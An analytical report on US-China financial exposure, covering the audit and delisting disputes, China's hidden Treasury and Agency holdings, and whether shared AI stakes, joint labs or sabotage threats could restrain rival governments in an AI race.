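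In August 2022 China agreed to let US inspectors review Chinese companies' audit papers in Hong Kong. That December the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, announced that it had full access, which lifted the threat of a trading ban.

Fear of mutual loss could explain this outcome, since a ban would have hurt both Chinese companies and their American shareholders. But Beijing made most of the concessions. It granted access it had refused for years, while Washington only refrained from carrying out its threat. Congress had made that threat when Chinese companies worth $2.2 trillion were trading in New York, and no member of either chamber recorded a vote against it. In late December 2022, after the inspections were finished, Congress shortened the deadline for any future dispute from three years to two.

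In Drezner's terms, this was successful compellence. The law also committed Washington in advance, which Schelling thought a threat needed. An official worried about American shareholders could not leave the deadline unenforced without the help of Congress.

Congress showed some concern for investors by allowing three years, which gave them time to move their money to Hong Kong. Few companies seemed alarmed at first. Chinese listings rose to 248 by May 2021, and Chinese companies raised $17.5 billion in American share sales in a year, more than four times the previous year's total, as Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

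Beijing also made the compromise easier to accept by giving up part of its stake. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave New York. Their departure meant that inspectors would see fewer of the papers Beijing had most reason to protect. The total value of the Chinese companies on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's list fell by more than half a trillion dollars that quarter, and the Commission attributes most of the fall to such departures.

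The value of the remaining companies rose by about $250 billion between September 2022 and January 2023, and the commission attributes much of this to the end of the threat. China also abandoned its strict Covid controls that December, which would have raised share prices anyway. Fear of losing access to American capital probably influenced Beijing and the companies that needed the money. There is much less evidence that American investors' exposure influenced Washington.

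The relief didn't fully repair the damage. Fortune reports that Chinese companies had begun seeking second listings in Hong Kong, and some investors swapped their New York shares for Hong Kong ones. In 2024 Alibaba upgraded its Hong Kong listing to a primary one, which opened it to mainland investors.

### The delisting threats of 2025

The threat of delisting returned during the tariff fight. On 9 April 2025, the day of Trump's tariff pause, an interviewer asked Bessent about removing Chinese companies from American exchanges. "I think everything's on the table," he said, adding that it would be Trump's decision (Axios' *Bessent doesn't rule out delisting Chinese stocks* (2025)). Republican officials in 21 states later urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, to investigate delisting.

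Goldman Sachs estimated that in a complete financial break, Americans might have to sell about $800 billion of Chinese shares, and Chinese investors about $370 billion of American shares and $1.3 trillion of bonds, according to NBC Miami. Goldman did not think this likely, and nothing close to it happened. The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, had indicated that he would keep the existing inspection process, and in August Bessent said that a forced delisting was not under active consideration. Chinese companies kept listing, with 36 American debuts in the first half of the year, a record pace (Semafor's *Record number of Chinese firms listing in US* (2025)).

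Washington may have held back to protect American investors, but a delisting would have cost them less than the headline figures suggest. An investor who owns Alibaba in New York can exchange the receipts for shares in Hong Kong. Bloomberg's *China Stocks Face Risk of $800 Billion US Outflows, Goldman Says* reports that only about 7% of the value of Chinese ADRs belonged to American institutions that might be unable to trade there. That would be less than $80 billion, even if every Chinese company in New York used ADRs. (Smaller companies with no Hong Kong listing would have given their shareholders no such exit.)

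The same exit made the threat less frightening to China's biggest companies. Washington therefore had little to gain by carrying out the threat, but keeping it could help in the negotiations. Eric Wong, a hedge fund manager, told The Wire China that the threat was "a tool in the toolkit of negotiation", or possibly "just a rattle".

New listings nearly stopped the following year, even though Washington had imposed no ban. Only two mainland companies listed in the United States in the first half of 2026, raising a combined $59.5 million (Wu, 2026, *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street*). More than 50 others were waiting for Beijing's approval in July. Companies still wanted New York's prestige and large pool of investors, so part of the obstacle was in China.

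American politicians have also kept up the pressure. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to restrict companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which had grown by 65 names in June. Among other things, they wanted exchanges to add a warning to those companies' ticker symbols (Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026)).

### When the losers are private investors

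China's American bonds belonged mostly to its central bank, so the government that would have decided whether to start a fight also owned the assets at risk. Hardly any of the American stake in China is owned by the US government. The US Treasury notes that the US government and central bank hold only a small share of American holdings of foreign securities. Private investors and pension funds own the rest.

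If a confrontation wiped out a fifth of the $830 billion that American institutions held in Chinese shares, the loss of $166 billion would be about half a percent of American GDP. Almost none of it would appear in the federal accounts. Millions of people would have a slightly smaller pension or a worse year in a fund, and many of them would not know that they had owned Chinese shares. A president who wanted to punish Beijing could ignore this loss much more easily than a central bank could ignore a loss on its own balance sheet.

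Washington has imposed such losses deliberately. In November 2020 Trump barred Americans from investing in companies that the Pentagon had listed as linked to the Chinese military. Beijing also can't be sure how much Washington cares about American shareholders, the same doubt Schelling raised about hostages.

Private investors who lose money from sanctions on China can, however, vote and lobby. The largest holders are few, rich and well connected, and Wall Street banks earn fees from Chinese share sales. These investors and banks should be better organized than the general public, which gains only a little from any one sanction.

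The record gives this reply limited support. Wall Street did not stop the 2020 audit law or persuade anyone to vote against it. Some state pension funds owned Chinese shares, yet officials in 21 states asked for the delisting inquiry. KrASIA reports that political pressure from their states led some pension funds to cut their Chinese holdings. Lobbying may still have worked in private, for example by lengthening the deadline in the 2020 law, and such lobbying would leave little evidence.

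The private investors who sold Treasuries in April 2025 probably restrained Washington without having to lobby it, because their selling raised the government's borrowing costs. A collapse in Alibaba's share price would hurt the company's shareholders but would not raise those costs, so the White House could decide how much the shareholders' losses mattered.

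## How China reduced and hid its exposure

A country's foreign assets restrain it only while its rival can threaten them. China has spent almost twenty years reducing its American holdings, hiding them or making them matter less, and the official figures suggest it has mostly succeeded. Its recorded holdings of Treasuries fell by $27 billion in September 2026 to about $564 billion, the lowest since July 2008, according to Yicai Global's *China Cuts US Treasury Holdings in September to Lowest Level* (2026). The U.S. Treasury published that figure on 18 November, and it was still the latest in early December. The recorded total is well under half of its 2013 peak, but China probably owns far more than the records show.

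Not all of September's $27 billion fall came from selling. The data reflect changes in bond prices as well as purchases and sales (Yicai, *中国继续大减美债 比利时和加拿大加仓*, 2026), and an index of Treasuries fell 2.2% that month. If China's bonds lost as much as the index, lower prices explain about $13 billion of the fall. Some bonds may also have matured. The financial analyst Zhao Qingming thought some foreign holders had not replaced bonds that matured in June (quoted in Ma, *Foreign holdings of US Treasury debt fall as countries seek currency diversification*, 2026).

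### Bonds in Belgium and Canada

The bigger problem is that when China moves bonds from a custodian in New York to one in Brussels, the TIC data show a fall in its holdings, although China still owns the bonds.

China could have moved Treasuries to custodians in Belgium and Canada, where recorded holdings have grown by more than China's have fallen. China's recorded holdings fell from $1 trillion in April 2022 to $591 billion in August 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Official data show China is dumping more U.S. Treasury debt*). In the five years to August 2026, Belgium's rose from $228 billion to $490.5 billion and Canada's from $169 billion to $465 billion, a combined increase of about $560 billion. This doesn't show that China owns the extra bonds, since banks and hedge funds also use custodians in those countries.

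In October 2026, three analysts at National Bank Financial, a Canadian investment bank, rejected the suspicion that China was buying US debt through Canada. According to a Chinese news report on their work, *加拿大专家驳斥中国借道买美债阴谋论 缺乏证据支持* (2026), Canadian investors' holdings of foreign bonds had grown by almost C$500 billion in five years, but about half of that came from revaluation and exchange rates rather than new purchases. The analysts thought demand from Canadian banks and other financial firms could explain the rise, and they found it far-fetched that such strictly regulated banks could conceal Chinese ownership.

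But a Canadian bank wouldn't have to conceal anything to hold Treasuries for a foreign client. It could keep them with a bank in New York, which would report them as Canadian. The point about revaluation also makes the rise harder to explain. If Canadians bought only about C$250 billion of foreign bonds of all kinds (less than US$250 billion), their purchases can't easily account for a US$296 billion rise in Treasuries alone. Unless the two sets of statistics cover different institutions, some of those Treasuries must belong to non-Canadians. Those owners could be from anywhere, so the gap is only weak evidence about China.

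### How Setser looks for the missing bonds

Setser set out his current method in May 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Finding China in the U.S. TIC Data*. He used to add Belgium's long-term Treasuries to China's, for three reasons. Belgian institutions rarely bought Treasuries directly, so the bonds held there had come from London, Paris or Hong Kong. SAFE owned part of Euroclear, the large Belgian custodian. And from 2010 to 2016, Belgium's holdings rose and fell with China's reserves rather than with the holdings of other financial centers.

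The last reason was the best, and it no longer applies. Since about 2020, Treasuries in Belgium, Luxembourg, France and the UK have all risen together, while China's official reserves have been roughly flat. Setser suspects that China now spreads its bonds among several custodians. He therefore assigns China 20% of the Treasuries in all four countries, starting during the pandemic. (He leaves out Ireland, where he thinks most of the bonds belong to American companies avoiding tax.)

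The 20% is an assumption about China's share, not a measurement. Belgium has about a fifth of the four countries' Treasuries, so the new method gives nearly the same total as the old one. Setser accepts that the new method deserves less confidence, and he also tries 30%.

That choice makes a large difference because, according to U.S. Treasury figures for June 2025, the four countries held $2,071 billion of Treasuries, while China's recorded holdings were $756 billion.

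| Share of the four countries' Treasuries assigned to China | Amount added ($bn) | China's total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 756 |
| 20% | 414 | 1,170 |
| 30% | 621 | 1,378 |

These totals are slightly higher than Setser's method would give, because they include short-term bills held in the four countries, while he adjusts only for longer-term bonds. The Edge Singapore reports that his own estimate was more than $1 trillion when the official figure was $683 billion.

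Setser then makes a separate adjustment for Agency bonds. China's holdings with American custodians fell from more than $250 billion to about $150 billion after the end of 2023. Canada had never been a big buyer of Agencies, but its holdings jumped in the June 2021 survey and kept rising through 2024. Luxembourg's and France's holdings rose substantially in 2024 and 2025. A market insider had also told Setser that the Canadian figures looked suspicious.

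| What Setser counts as Chinese | China's Agency bonds |
|---|---|
| Bonds with American custodians only | about $150bn |
| Also the rise in Canada, Luxembourg and France since about 2022 | about $300bn |
| Also the jump in French and Canadian holdings in June 2021 | almost $400bn |
| All the Agencies in Canada and the European centers | up to $500bn |

Setser prefers $300 billion and calls the exercise "as much an art as a science". (Ma presents the $300 billion and $500 billion as estimates of China's total holdings, but they cover only Agencies.)

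Setser estimates that American assets still make up 50 to 55% of China's reserves. With reserves of about $3.5 trillion, that would be between $1.75 trillion and $1.9 trillion. He gives a range partly because he can't tell how many of China's American shares belong to SAFE and how many to the country's sovereign wealth fund.

The true margin of error must be wider, because the difference between $300 billion and $500 billion of Agencies alone is almost six percentage points of the reserves. Setser's reasoning is also slightly circular, since he rejects the $500 billion figure partly because it would mean the dollar's share was rising. His estimate is therefore better evidence that China hasn't abandoned the dollar than of the dollar's exact share. At the other extreme, if none of the bonds held in Europe or Canada were Chinese, China's recorded Treasuries and Agencies would come to only about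 20% of its reserves. SAFE would then have moved a huge sum, with little trace, into other currencies where it would probably have earned less.

### Selling, moving and outgrowing the bonds

China can sell its dollar assets, move them to another custodian, or keep them while its economy grows enough that they matter less. These changes have different effects, but people often confuse them.

| What China does | Loss if the dollar falls | Exposure to an asset freeze | Weight in the US bond market |
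|---|---|---|---|
| Sells dollar assets and buys others | Smaller | Smaller only if the money also leaves America's allies | Smaller |
| Moves dollar assets to a custodian abroad | Unchanged | Perhaps a little smaller if Washington acts alone | Unchanged |
| Keeps its dollar assets while its economy grows | Unchanged in dollars, smaller relative to GDP | Unchanged in dollars, smaller relative to GDP | Unchanged, unless the market grows too |

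China sold Treasuries in 2015 and 2016 to support the renminbi. It had also reduced the dollar's share of its reserves, from 79% in 2005 to about 59% in 2015, according to SAFE annual reports cited by Setser. But the reserves grew so fast that China's dollar holdings still rose over that decade, from about $650 billion to well over $1.7 trillion.

The decline since 2022 looks more like a reshuffling of China's holdings than a reduction. China's bond holdings at American custodians began to fall right after Western governments froze Russia's reserves. In *Power and Financial Interdependence*, Setser found no noticeable shift in the Chinese state's foreign portfolio after the freeze. Larger holdings of Agency bonds, and probably of Treasuries held abroad, had largely offset the fall in Treasuries at American custodians.

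China's economic growth did the most to reduce the burden of a loss on its American assets. Its visible holdings fell from 30% of GDP in mid-2008 to less than 10% at the end of 2023. If China had kept its 2008 holdings of $1.2 trillion unchanged, they would still have fallen to about 7% of GDP by 2023, because the economy grew from about $4 trillion to about $18 trillion.

A 10% fall in the dollar against the renminbi would have cost China $120 billion, or 3% of GDP, in mid-2008, but less than 1% of GDP at the end of 2023. Even with the hidden bonds included, the loss would now be between $175 billion and $190 billion on Setser's estimate, or about 0.9% of a GDP of roughly $20 trillion.

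In the inequality for restraint, *V* has therefore fallen by about two-thirds relative to China's economy. Most of the fall came from China's economic growth rather than from withdrawing the assets it had at risk. As China got richer, a loss that might once have made its leaders hesitate became easier to bear.

Moving bonds to another custodian doesn't reduce *V*, since Beijing still knows what it owns. But it can mislead Washington, which may conclude from the official figures that China has little left to lose and so underestimate how much restraint China will show. The move may also protect Chinese officials from the kind of criticism that followed the Blackstone investment.

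### Why Beijing wanted less exposure

Before the 2008 crisis, Chinese leaders were already worried that the public would blame them for financing unsound American policies, according to Setser, who draws on Zoe Liu's study of China's sovereign funds. Nationalists complained that China was funding its main rival. The US Treasury criticized China for buying dollars to hold down the renminbi.

Returns were also poor. Treasury yields had been falling since the 1980s, and by Liu's account the dollar lost about 25% against a basket of other major currencies between 2002 and 2006. When reserves passed $3 trillion in March 2011, more people in China called for the government to spend the money on development. Zhou Xiaochuan, the central bank governor, publicly acknowledged that the reserves were larger than China needed.

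The government had already begun to look for better uses for its foreign reserves. It created its sovereign wealth fund in 2007, and SAFE later helped finance two state policy banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China. Both banks lent heavily to poorer countries, including through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program to build ports, railways and power plants abroad. Setser cites an estimate of $900 billion for the two banks' total lending, comparable to China's holdings of Treasuries. By 2022 the Chinese state had about $6 trillion of foreign assets, and Treasuries, including those at Euroclear, made up about a sixth.

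These loans gave China influence over borrowers and a say in strategic projects, but they were riskier than Treasuries. China had become less dependent on one large debtor but more dependent on many weak ones. When Zambia and Sri Lanka defaulted, it had to disclose debts it had kept secret and negotiate while the IMF set the overall terms. The United States also has some power over the loans, since sanctions can interfere with repayments in dollars.

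The freeze of about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022 came after most of the diversification, so it can't explain most of it. But Beijing did learn from the freeze that reserves give limited protection against sanctions. After the 2014 sanctions, Russia's central bank could use its reserves to supply the dollars that foreigners no longer lent, but in 2022 it lost access to much of those reserves.

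Russia had also seen the United States freeze Libyan and Iranian reserves, and had moved much of its own money out of dollars and American custodians. But the G7 froze its euros as well. China's central bank reportedly met bankers in April 2022 to discuss how to protect its assets from sanctions.

Other official warnings have been more limited. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had advised financial institutions against holding large amounts of US government debt. Fortune (2026), citing the UBS economist Paul Donovan, noted that the advice did not cover official holdings and that China's banks are not major participants in the Treasury market.

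### Why a full exit is hard

A country that earns more abroad than it spends there ends up with claims on foreigners. China's trade surplus was $1.2 trillion in 2025, the largest any country had ever recorded, and reached $938 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Ma's October article in *Fortune*. Patterson and Mallaby point out that China's current account surplus for 2025 was also its largest ever relative to the world economy.

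If a Chinese exporter earns $100, it can keep the money abroad or sell it to a state bank, or the money can end up at the central bank. Where the money goes affects which Chinese institution is exposed, but not the country's total exposure. Buying euros with the $100 only replaces a claim on America with a claim on Europe. To reduce its total foreign claims, China would have to spend more abroad than it earns, but its surplus is adding to them.

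Setser suspects that Chinese state institutions have absorbed a lot of this money without reporting it as reserves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Three Questions About China's Hidden Foreign Exchange Assets* (November 2026), he estimates that the central bank and state banks bought $500 billion to $600 billion of foreign currency in the latest twelve months, while the central bank's own foreign assets grew by only about $50 billion. The cumulative gap has reached $1 trillion.

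He also can't account for the interest on China's reserves. Reserves of about $3 trillion should earn around $100 billion a year, or about $1 trillion over a decade, but the central bank's foreign assets have barely changed since the end of 2016. One possible explanation is that SAFE passes foreign currency to state banks or policy banks. Dollars it lends to a Chinese bank no longer count as reserves, because the borrower isn't foreign.

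The central bank denies having hidden reserves, and many people in Asia and some at the IMF believe it. Setser's figures need explaining, but they don't show where the money is. If the missing $1 trillion were all in dollars and the Chinese state bore the currency risk, a 10% fall in the dollar would cost China another $100 billion. That would bring the total loss to about 1.4% of GDP, still less than half the 2008 figure.

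Some of the state banks' dollars reach the Treasury market indirectly. The banks lend to other banks, which lend to hedge funds, and the funds buy Treasuries. Setser thinks this has been the state banks' main effect on the market. China has no claim on those Treasuries, but if its banks suddenly stopped lending, some of the funds might have to sell them.

Foreign governments could not freeze gold held in a vault in China. But the central bank's accounts suggest that it has bought only a little more than 10 million ounces since the freeze on Russia's reserves, and that higher prices explain most of the rise in the value of its gold. At about $4,100 an ounce, the price Yicai reported in November 2026, those purchases are worth roughly $41 billion, just over 1% of China's reserves, though many people suspect that the bank has bought more than it admits. Replacing $1.75 trillion of American assets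 with gold would take more than 13,000 tonnes, well over three years of the world's mine production, and buying that much would push the price up sharply.

Russia could keep some of its wealth at home, but most of China's savings abroad have to stay in rich countries' markets. Setser points out that no friendly economy is large enough to take the $5 trillion to $6 trillion the Chinese state has invested abroad.

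Moving the bonds to Belgium, Luxembourg, France, Britain or Canada doesn't help much either. All five took part in the sanctions on Russia and could join the United States in freezing China's assets. Custody abroad might help if Washington acted alone, for example in a trade dispute that Europe wanted to stay out of. But a Belgian custodian normally holds its Treasuries through an American institution, where the president can order them frozen. Washington would first need to find out which ones were China's, which could delay a freeze.

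When a frozen bond matures at Euroclear in Belgium, the money goes into a deposit that pays the owner no interest. If China had $400 billion of frozen bonds there and could otherwise have earned 4%, it would lose $16 billion a year once they had all matured. Setser thinks this is one reason China has spread its holdings beyond Belgium.

China's other defense is to settle more of its trade in renminbi, so that it could keep paying for imports if it lost access to its dollars and euros. This has had limited success outside its trade with Russia, because foreigners find renminbi hard to use elsewhere and know that Beijing could freeze their holdings too.

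## What the record implies for AI stakes designed to restrain rivals

For almost twenty years, China has tried to limit how much it could be hurt through its American assets. Several writers on AI want the United States and China to do roughly the opposite by giving each other something to lose. An AI stake is a share in the ownership, profits, models or computing power of an AI project, held by a rival state or its firms. Supporters hope that a government with such a stake would be less tempted to race for the most powerful AI, or to attack a rival that was ahead.

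They mostly compare AI with nuclear weapons, defense contractors or multinational companies. The comparison with China's Treasury holdings is this report's own inference from the financial record. It is useful because both cases raise the question of whether a government will hold back to protect something its rival can take away.

### Proposals to share AI with a rival

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments jointly back the best AI lab in the world. They would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and put their AI funding into the merged lab. The lab would build one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values.

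Goldstein and Salib think the loser of an AI race could face an enemy with unbeatable military power, so a country that was falling behind might attack before it was too late. They don't expect the two governments to agree to stop, because AI could also cure diseases and make countries rich. They propose sharing instead. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so if the leader shares its best model, the other country catches up at once. But a leader that only promised to share could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. They would therefore make a joint lab the best in the world, so that a government using its models knows it isn't behind.

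The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs the models, roughly equally. A country with 10,000 times less inference compute than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model, so having the model would do little to reassure it.

A joint lab would restrain governments mainly by reducing the gain from a hostile act, because a country can't dominate its rival with a model the rival also has. That gain is *G* in the inequality for restraint, *p* × *V* + *C* > *G*. China's Treasuries worked differently, by making a hostile act more expensive for China.

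The restraint depends on the joint lab staying ahead. Either government could copy the lab's latest model and give it to a secret national project, which would then start level with the lab. Goldstein and Salib rely on the lab having the best researchers and the most computing power, which would make it hard to overtake. But an equal split would leave each country with a huge stock of chips, and many chips that run models can also train them.

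The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a more commercial approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He wants people and governments around the world, including rivals, to buy shares in the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He suggests a high limit on any one country's stake, perhaps 20%. If a company were American, Washington would promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could also put many of its data centers abroad, where host governments might seize them if Washington broke its word.

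Bostrom writes that such a stake is at present "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own AGI projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He can imagine the stake tipping the balance if everyone could see that racing was extremely likely to end in a catastrophe. In that case, though, the prospect of catastrophe would restrain rivals more than the stake would.

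Other proposals would offer a rival benefits in return for restraint. In one scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States owns about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war. To avoid it, the United States lets China check that American AI development is moving slowly, and may also give China the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

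Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States, as the likely winner of the AI race, could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One of their more speculative answers is an escrow, in which a third party would hold American money or chips that Washington would forfeit if it broke its promise. They like chips because the United States could keep using them remotely while they sat in a country it didn't control.

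Many proposals for international AI projects leave rivals out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership in which American allies share the costs and contribute chips and researchers. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* focuses on a coalition of democracies. Its companion piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, acknowledges that such a coalition is less likely than a UN project to include China, and that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict. These projects might share AI more fairly among their members, but they would give China no stake to lose.

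Even the proposals that include rivals would each restrain only one government. If Beijing bought a fifth of an American AI company, it would have something at risk, but Washington would risk little except its reputation with other investors, since the company would already have the money. Washington might even be tempted to seize the shares, just as the captor in Williamson's example might keep an attractive daughter given as a hostage. American chips in escrow would restrain only Washington. For both governments to hold back, each would have to put something valuable within reach of the other, or of a third party willing to act.

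### Sabotage instead of a stake

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a way to restrain rivals without giving anyone a stake. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction" and summarize it in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. If a country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans in virtually every domain, its rivals could threaten cyberattacks on its data centers. The expectation of that threat might deter a government from trying to build it alone.

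In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%, which shows how a plausible threat can still be unreliable, though these estimates are one person's guesses.

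Sabotage has a big practical advantage over a shared stake because it requires no agreement, so neither government has to sell shares to the other or trust a custodian. Sabotage also removes what would make a hostile project worthwhile, whereas a government that lost some shares might still continue the project.

The drawback of sabotage is that a government that ignores it may invite something worse, whereas ignoring the loss of a stake leaves a government poorer. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking to nuclear explosions high above the United States. He also notes that no obvious event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable, so a country could move forward in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. He adds that vague threats can still deter. Russia, for example, has reason to be careful with its aircraft near NATO countries even though it doesn't know exactly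 what would get one shot down.

Patell and Guest's escrow borrows from both approaches. If the United States attacked and a third country then destroyed the chips it was holding, this would amount to sabotage Washington had agreed to in advance. That should make retaliation less likely, although a government aggressive enough to break the agreement might retaliate anyway.

### Five questions for an AI stake

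The financial record suggests five questions about any stake that is supposed to keep a government from defecting, or breaking the arrangement:

1. Is it large relative to the gain from defecting? In mid-2008 a 10% fall in the dollar would have cost China about 3% of GDP, a lot to lose over tariffs but probably not over Taiwan.
2. Can anyone replace it? The Federal Reserve replaced China as a buyer of Agency bonds, but nobody could quickly replace Chinese rare earths.
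3. Can the owner withdraw it unseen? China's use of foreign custodians makes it hard to tell how much it still has at risk.
4. Will defecting really lead to forfeiture? Western governments froze Russia's reserves after an invasion, but Washington left China's alone through every dispute over trade and Taiwan.
5. Does the loss fall on the people who decide? Congress threatened to delist Chinese companies even though American investors owned hundreds of billions of dollars of Chinese shares.

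The answers depend on what the rival owns.

| | Shares | Profit payments | Model access | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough? | Perhaps, and the value can grow with AI | Only future payments count | Depends on how much better the next model is | Potentially very large |
| Hard to replace? | No, as a source of money | No | Less so as the rival's own models improve | Yes, for advanced chips |
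| Hard to withdraw unseen? | No, because owners can hedge | Fairly | No, if the rival has a copy | Yes, if inspectors know where the chips are |
| Likely to be forfeited? | The host country can freeze them | The payer can stop paying | Only hosted access and future models | The host can cut off access |
| Who loses? | A state fund or private investors | Whoever receives the payments | The companies and agencies that use the model | The companies and agencies that use the chips |

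Owning shares in a company gives a rival a clear reason not to sabotage it. If Beijing owned a fifth of an American AI company and sabotaged its data centers, Beijing would almost certainly lose money without Washington doing anything. But if Beijing set up a secret competitor instead, its shares might keep most of their value until the competitor succeeded, so someone would have to confiscate them to penalize Beijing before then.

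Bostrom wants to make confiscation as difficult and costly as possible so that foreigners will feel safe buying shares, but a stake that nobody can take away gives its owner little reason to show restraint. A contract would have to protect the shares unless the owner committed a breach, as defined by prior agreement, and Washington would have an interest in claiming that Beijing had committed one.

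An owner can also escape the risk while appearing to keep it. Beijing could hold its shares and have a friendly fund bet against the same company, much as Asian insurers could hedge their dollar bonds in April 2025. The bet might not appear in a public share register, even though the shares would.

Profit payments are simpler because the payer can stop them, but money already paid no longer restrains anyone. Washington's share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales to China gave it a direct financial interest in Chinese AI, but that didn't stop it from tightening its chip controls in November 2026.

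### Copies and chips

Giving a rival a copy of a model is cheap for the reason Goldstein and Salib describe, and this makes the copy a poor means of restraint. Once Beijing has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can run the model for as long as it has chips. The United States could withhold only the next version. Losing access to that version might still be a serious penalty if models were improving quickly, since Beijing's copy would soon be out of date, but the penalty would be weak if progress slowed or China could make its own next version.

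Even without a treaty, American companies already depend on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of businesses' AI use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But anyone can download an open model, so Beijing couldn't switch off the copies Americans already have.

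Access to a model on its owner's computers is different because the owner can end it. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to restrict foreigners' use of two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the restrictions later ended. Hosted access can be withdrawn and restored, much like a rare earth license. This makes it less reassuring to the country that depends on it, which may build its own model as a result.

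Computing power is the best candidate for a stake that can be lost. Chinese companies have been able to rent American chips in data centers outside China. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, those data centers need a license to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a way around existing export controls. Washington wasn't trying to create a stake that would restrain China, but it showed that it could withdraw Chinese companies' access to computing power.

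The location of the chips determines who is restrained. If each country kept its half of the joint lab's computing power at home, neither could cut the other off. That would preserve a balance of power, but neither government would hold the other's chips hostage. If China's half were in Nevada and America's half in Guizhou, each government could shut off the other's chips. Each would also have a reason to seize them in a crisis, because doing so would double its own supply.

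Williamson advised offering a hostage that the other side doesn't want to keep. For chips, that might mean hardware that the host could disable but couldn't use. Bostrom mentions a related arrangement in which a set number of parties would have to approve before anyone could remotely disable the hardware. This is only an idea so far, and each government would have to be sure the other had left no hidden way around it. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the owner would have to keep replacing them or the stake would shrink.

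The last question, about who bears the loss, may have a better answer for AI than it did for shares in Alibaba. Bostrom hopes that powerful people in many countries would invest their own money and then defend the company's property rights. Governments may become owners too. Angela Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, discusses reports that both governments are considering stakes in their own countries' AI companies. But such stakes would give each government more reason to want its own side to win.

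### A trade dispute and a race, with invented numbers

Suppose Beijing owns shares worth $400 billion, or about 2% of China's GDP, in an American AI company. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the inequality works.

In a hypothetical trade dispute, Beijing expects to gain $100 billion from a hostile measure that would break its agreement with Washington. It sees a 50% chance of losing the shares, worth $400 billion, and expects $50 billion in other costs. Its expected loss is 0.5 × $400 billion + $50 billion = $250 billion, which is more than the gain, so it holds back.

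Now suppose Beijing believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other permanently, and values that position at $50 trillion. A secret project that raised its chance of winning from 30% to 40% would be worth $5 trillion, twenty times the expected loss. At the same 50% chance of forfeiture, the stake would have to be worth almost $10 trillion, about half of China's GDP, to deter Beijing.

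Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. AI would make the winner so rich that today's huge sums would look trivial, so a government might willingly sacrifice its stake to win. They suggest that the amount in escrow could grow along with the economy. Shares in a successful AI company would provide some of that growth automatically.

If the company grows to be worth $30 trillion and Beijing owns 20% of it, Beijing's stake is worth $6 trillion. With a 90% chance of forfeiture, the expected loss is about $5.45 trillion, just enough to outweigh the gain. But a country that has won the race might be able to force its rival to return the shares, a version of Patell and Guest's worry that an aggressive United States could steal its assets out of escrow. Forfeiture would then matter only in the 60% of cases in which the project fails to win. The chance of a lasting loss would fall to 0.9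 × 0.6 = 54%, and the expected loss would again be too small to restrain Beijing.

| Situation | *p* | *V* ($bn) | *C* ($bn) | Expected loss ($bn) | *G* ($bn) | Does Beijing hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade dispute | 50% | 400 | 50 | 250 | 100 | Yes |
| Race, same stake | 50% | 400 | 50 | 250 | 5,000 | No |
| Race, stake grows with AI | 90% | 6,000 | 50 | 5,450 | 5,000 | Barely |
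| Race, winner can recover its stake | 54% | 6,000 | 50 | 3,290 | 5,000 | No |

The example overstates how well the stake would restrain Beijing, because it leaves out Beijing's fear that Washington is racing in secret too. Beijing might value avoiding domination by the United States as much as dominating it, and counting that would raise *G* further.

The most important number is *G*, the value of winning, and it may be far too high. Delaney notes that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before an opponent could respond. If Beijing thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that lasting dominance was possible, *G* would fall from $5 trillion to $500 billion. The original $400 billion stake would still be too small, but the $6 trillion one would be more than enough. Patell and Guest similarly argue that reassurance becomes much easier when rivals doubt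 that the United States could achieve dominance or would want to abuse it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China isn't obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to race if people keep describing a race. A shared stake would therefore have a better chance of restraining both sides if they agreed to it early, while leaders still doubted that the winner would take everything.

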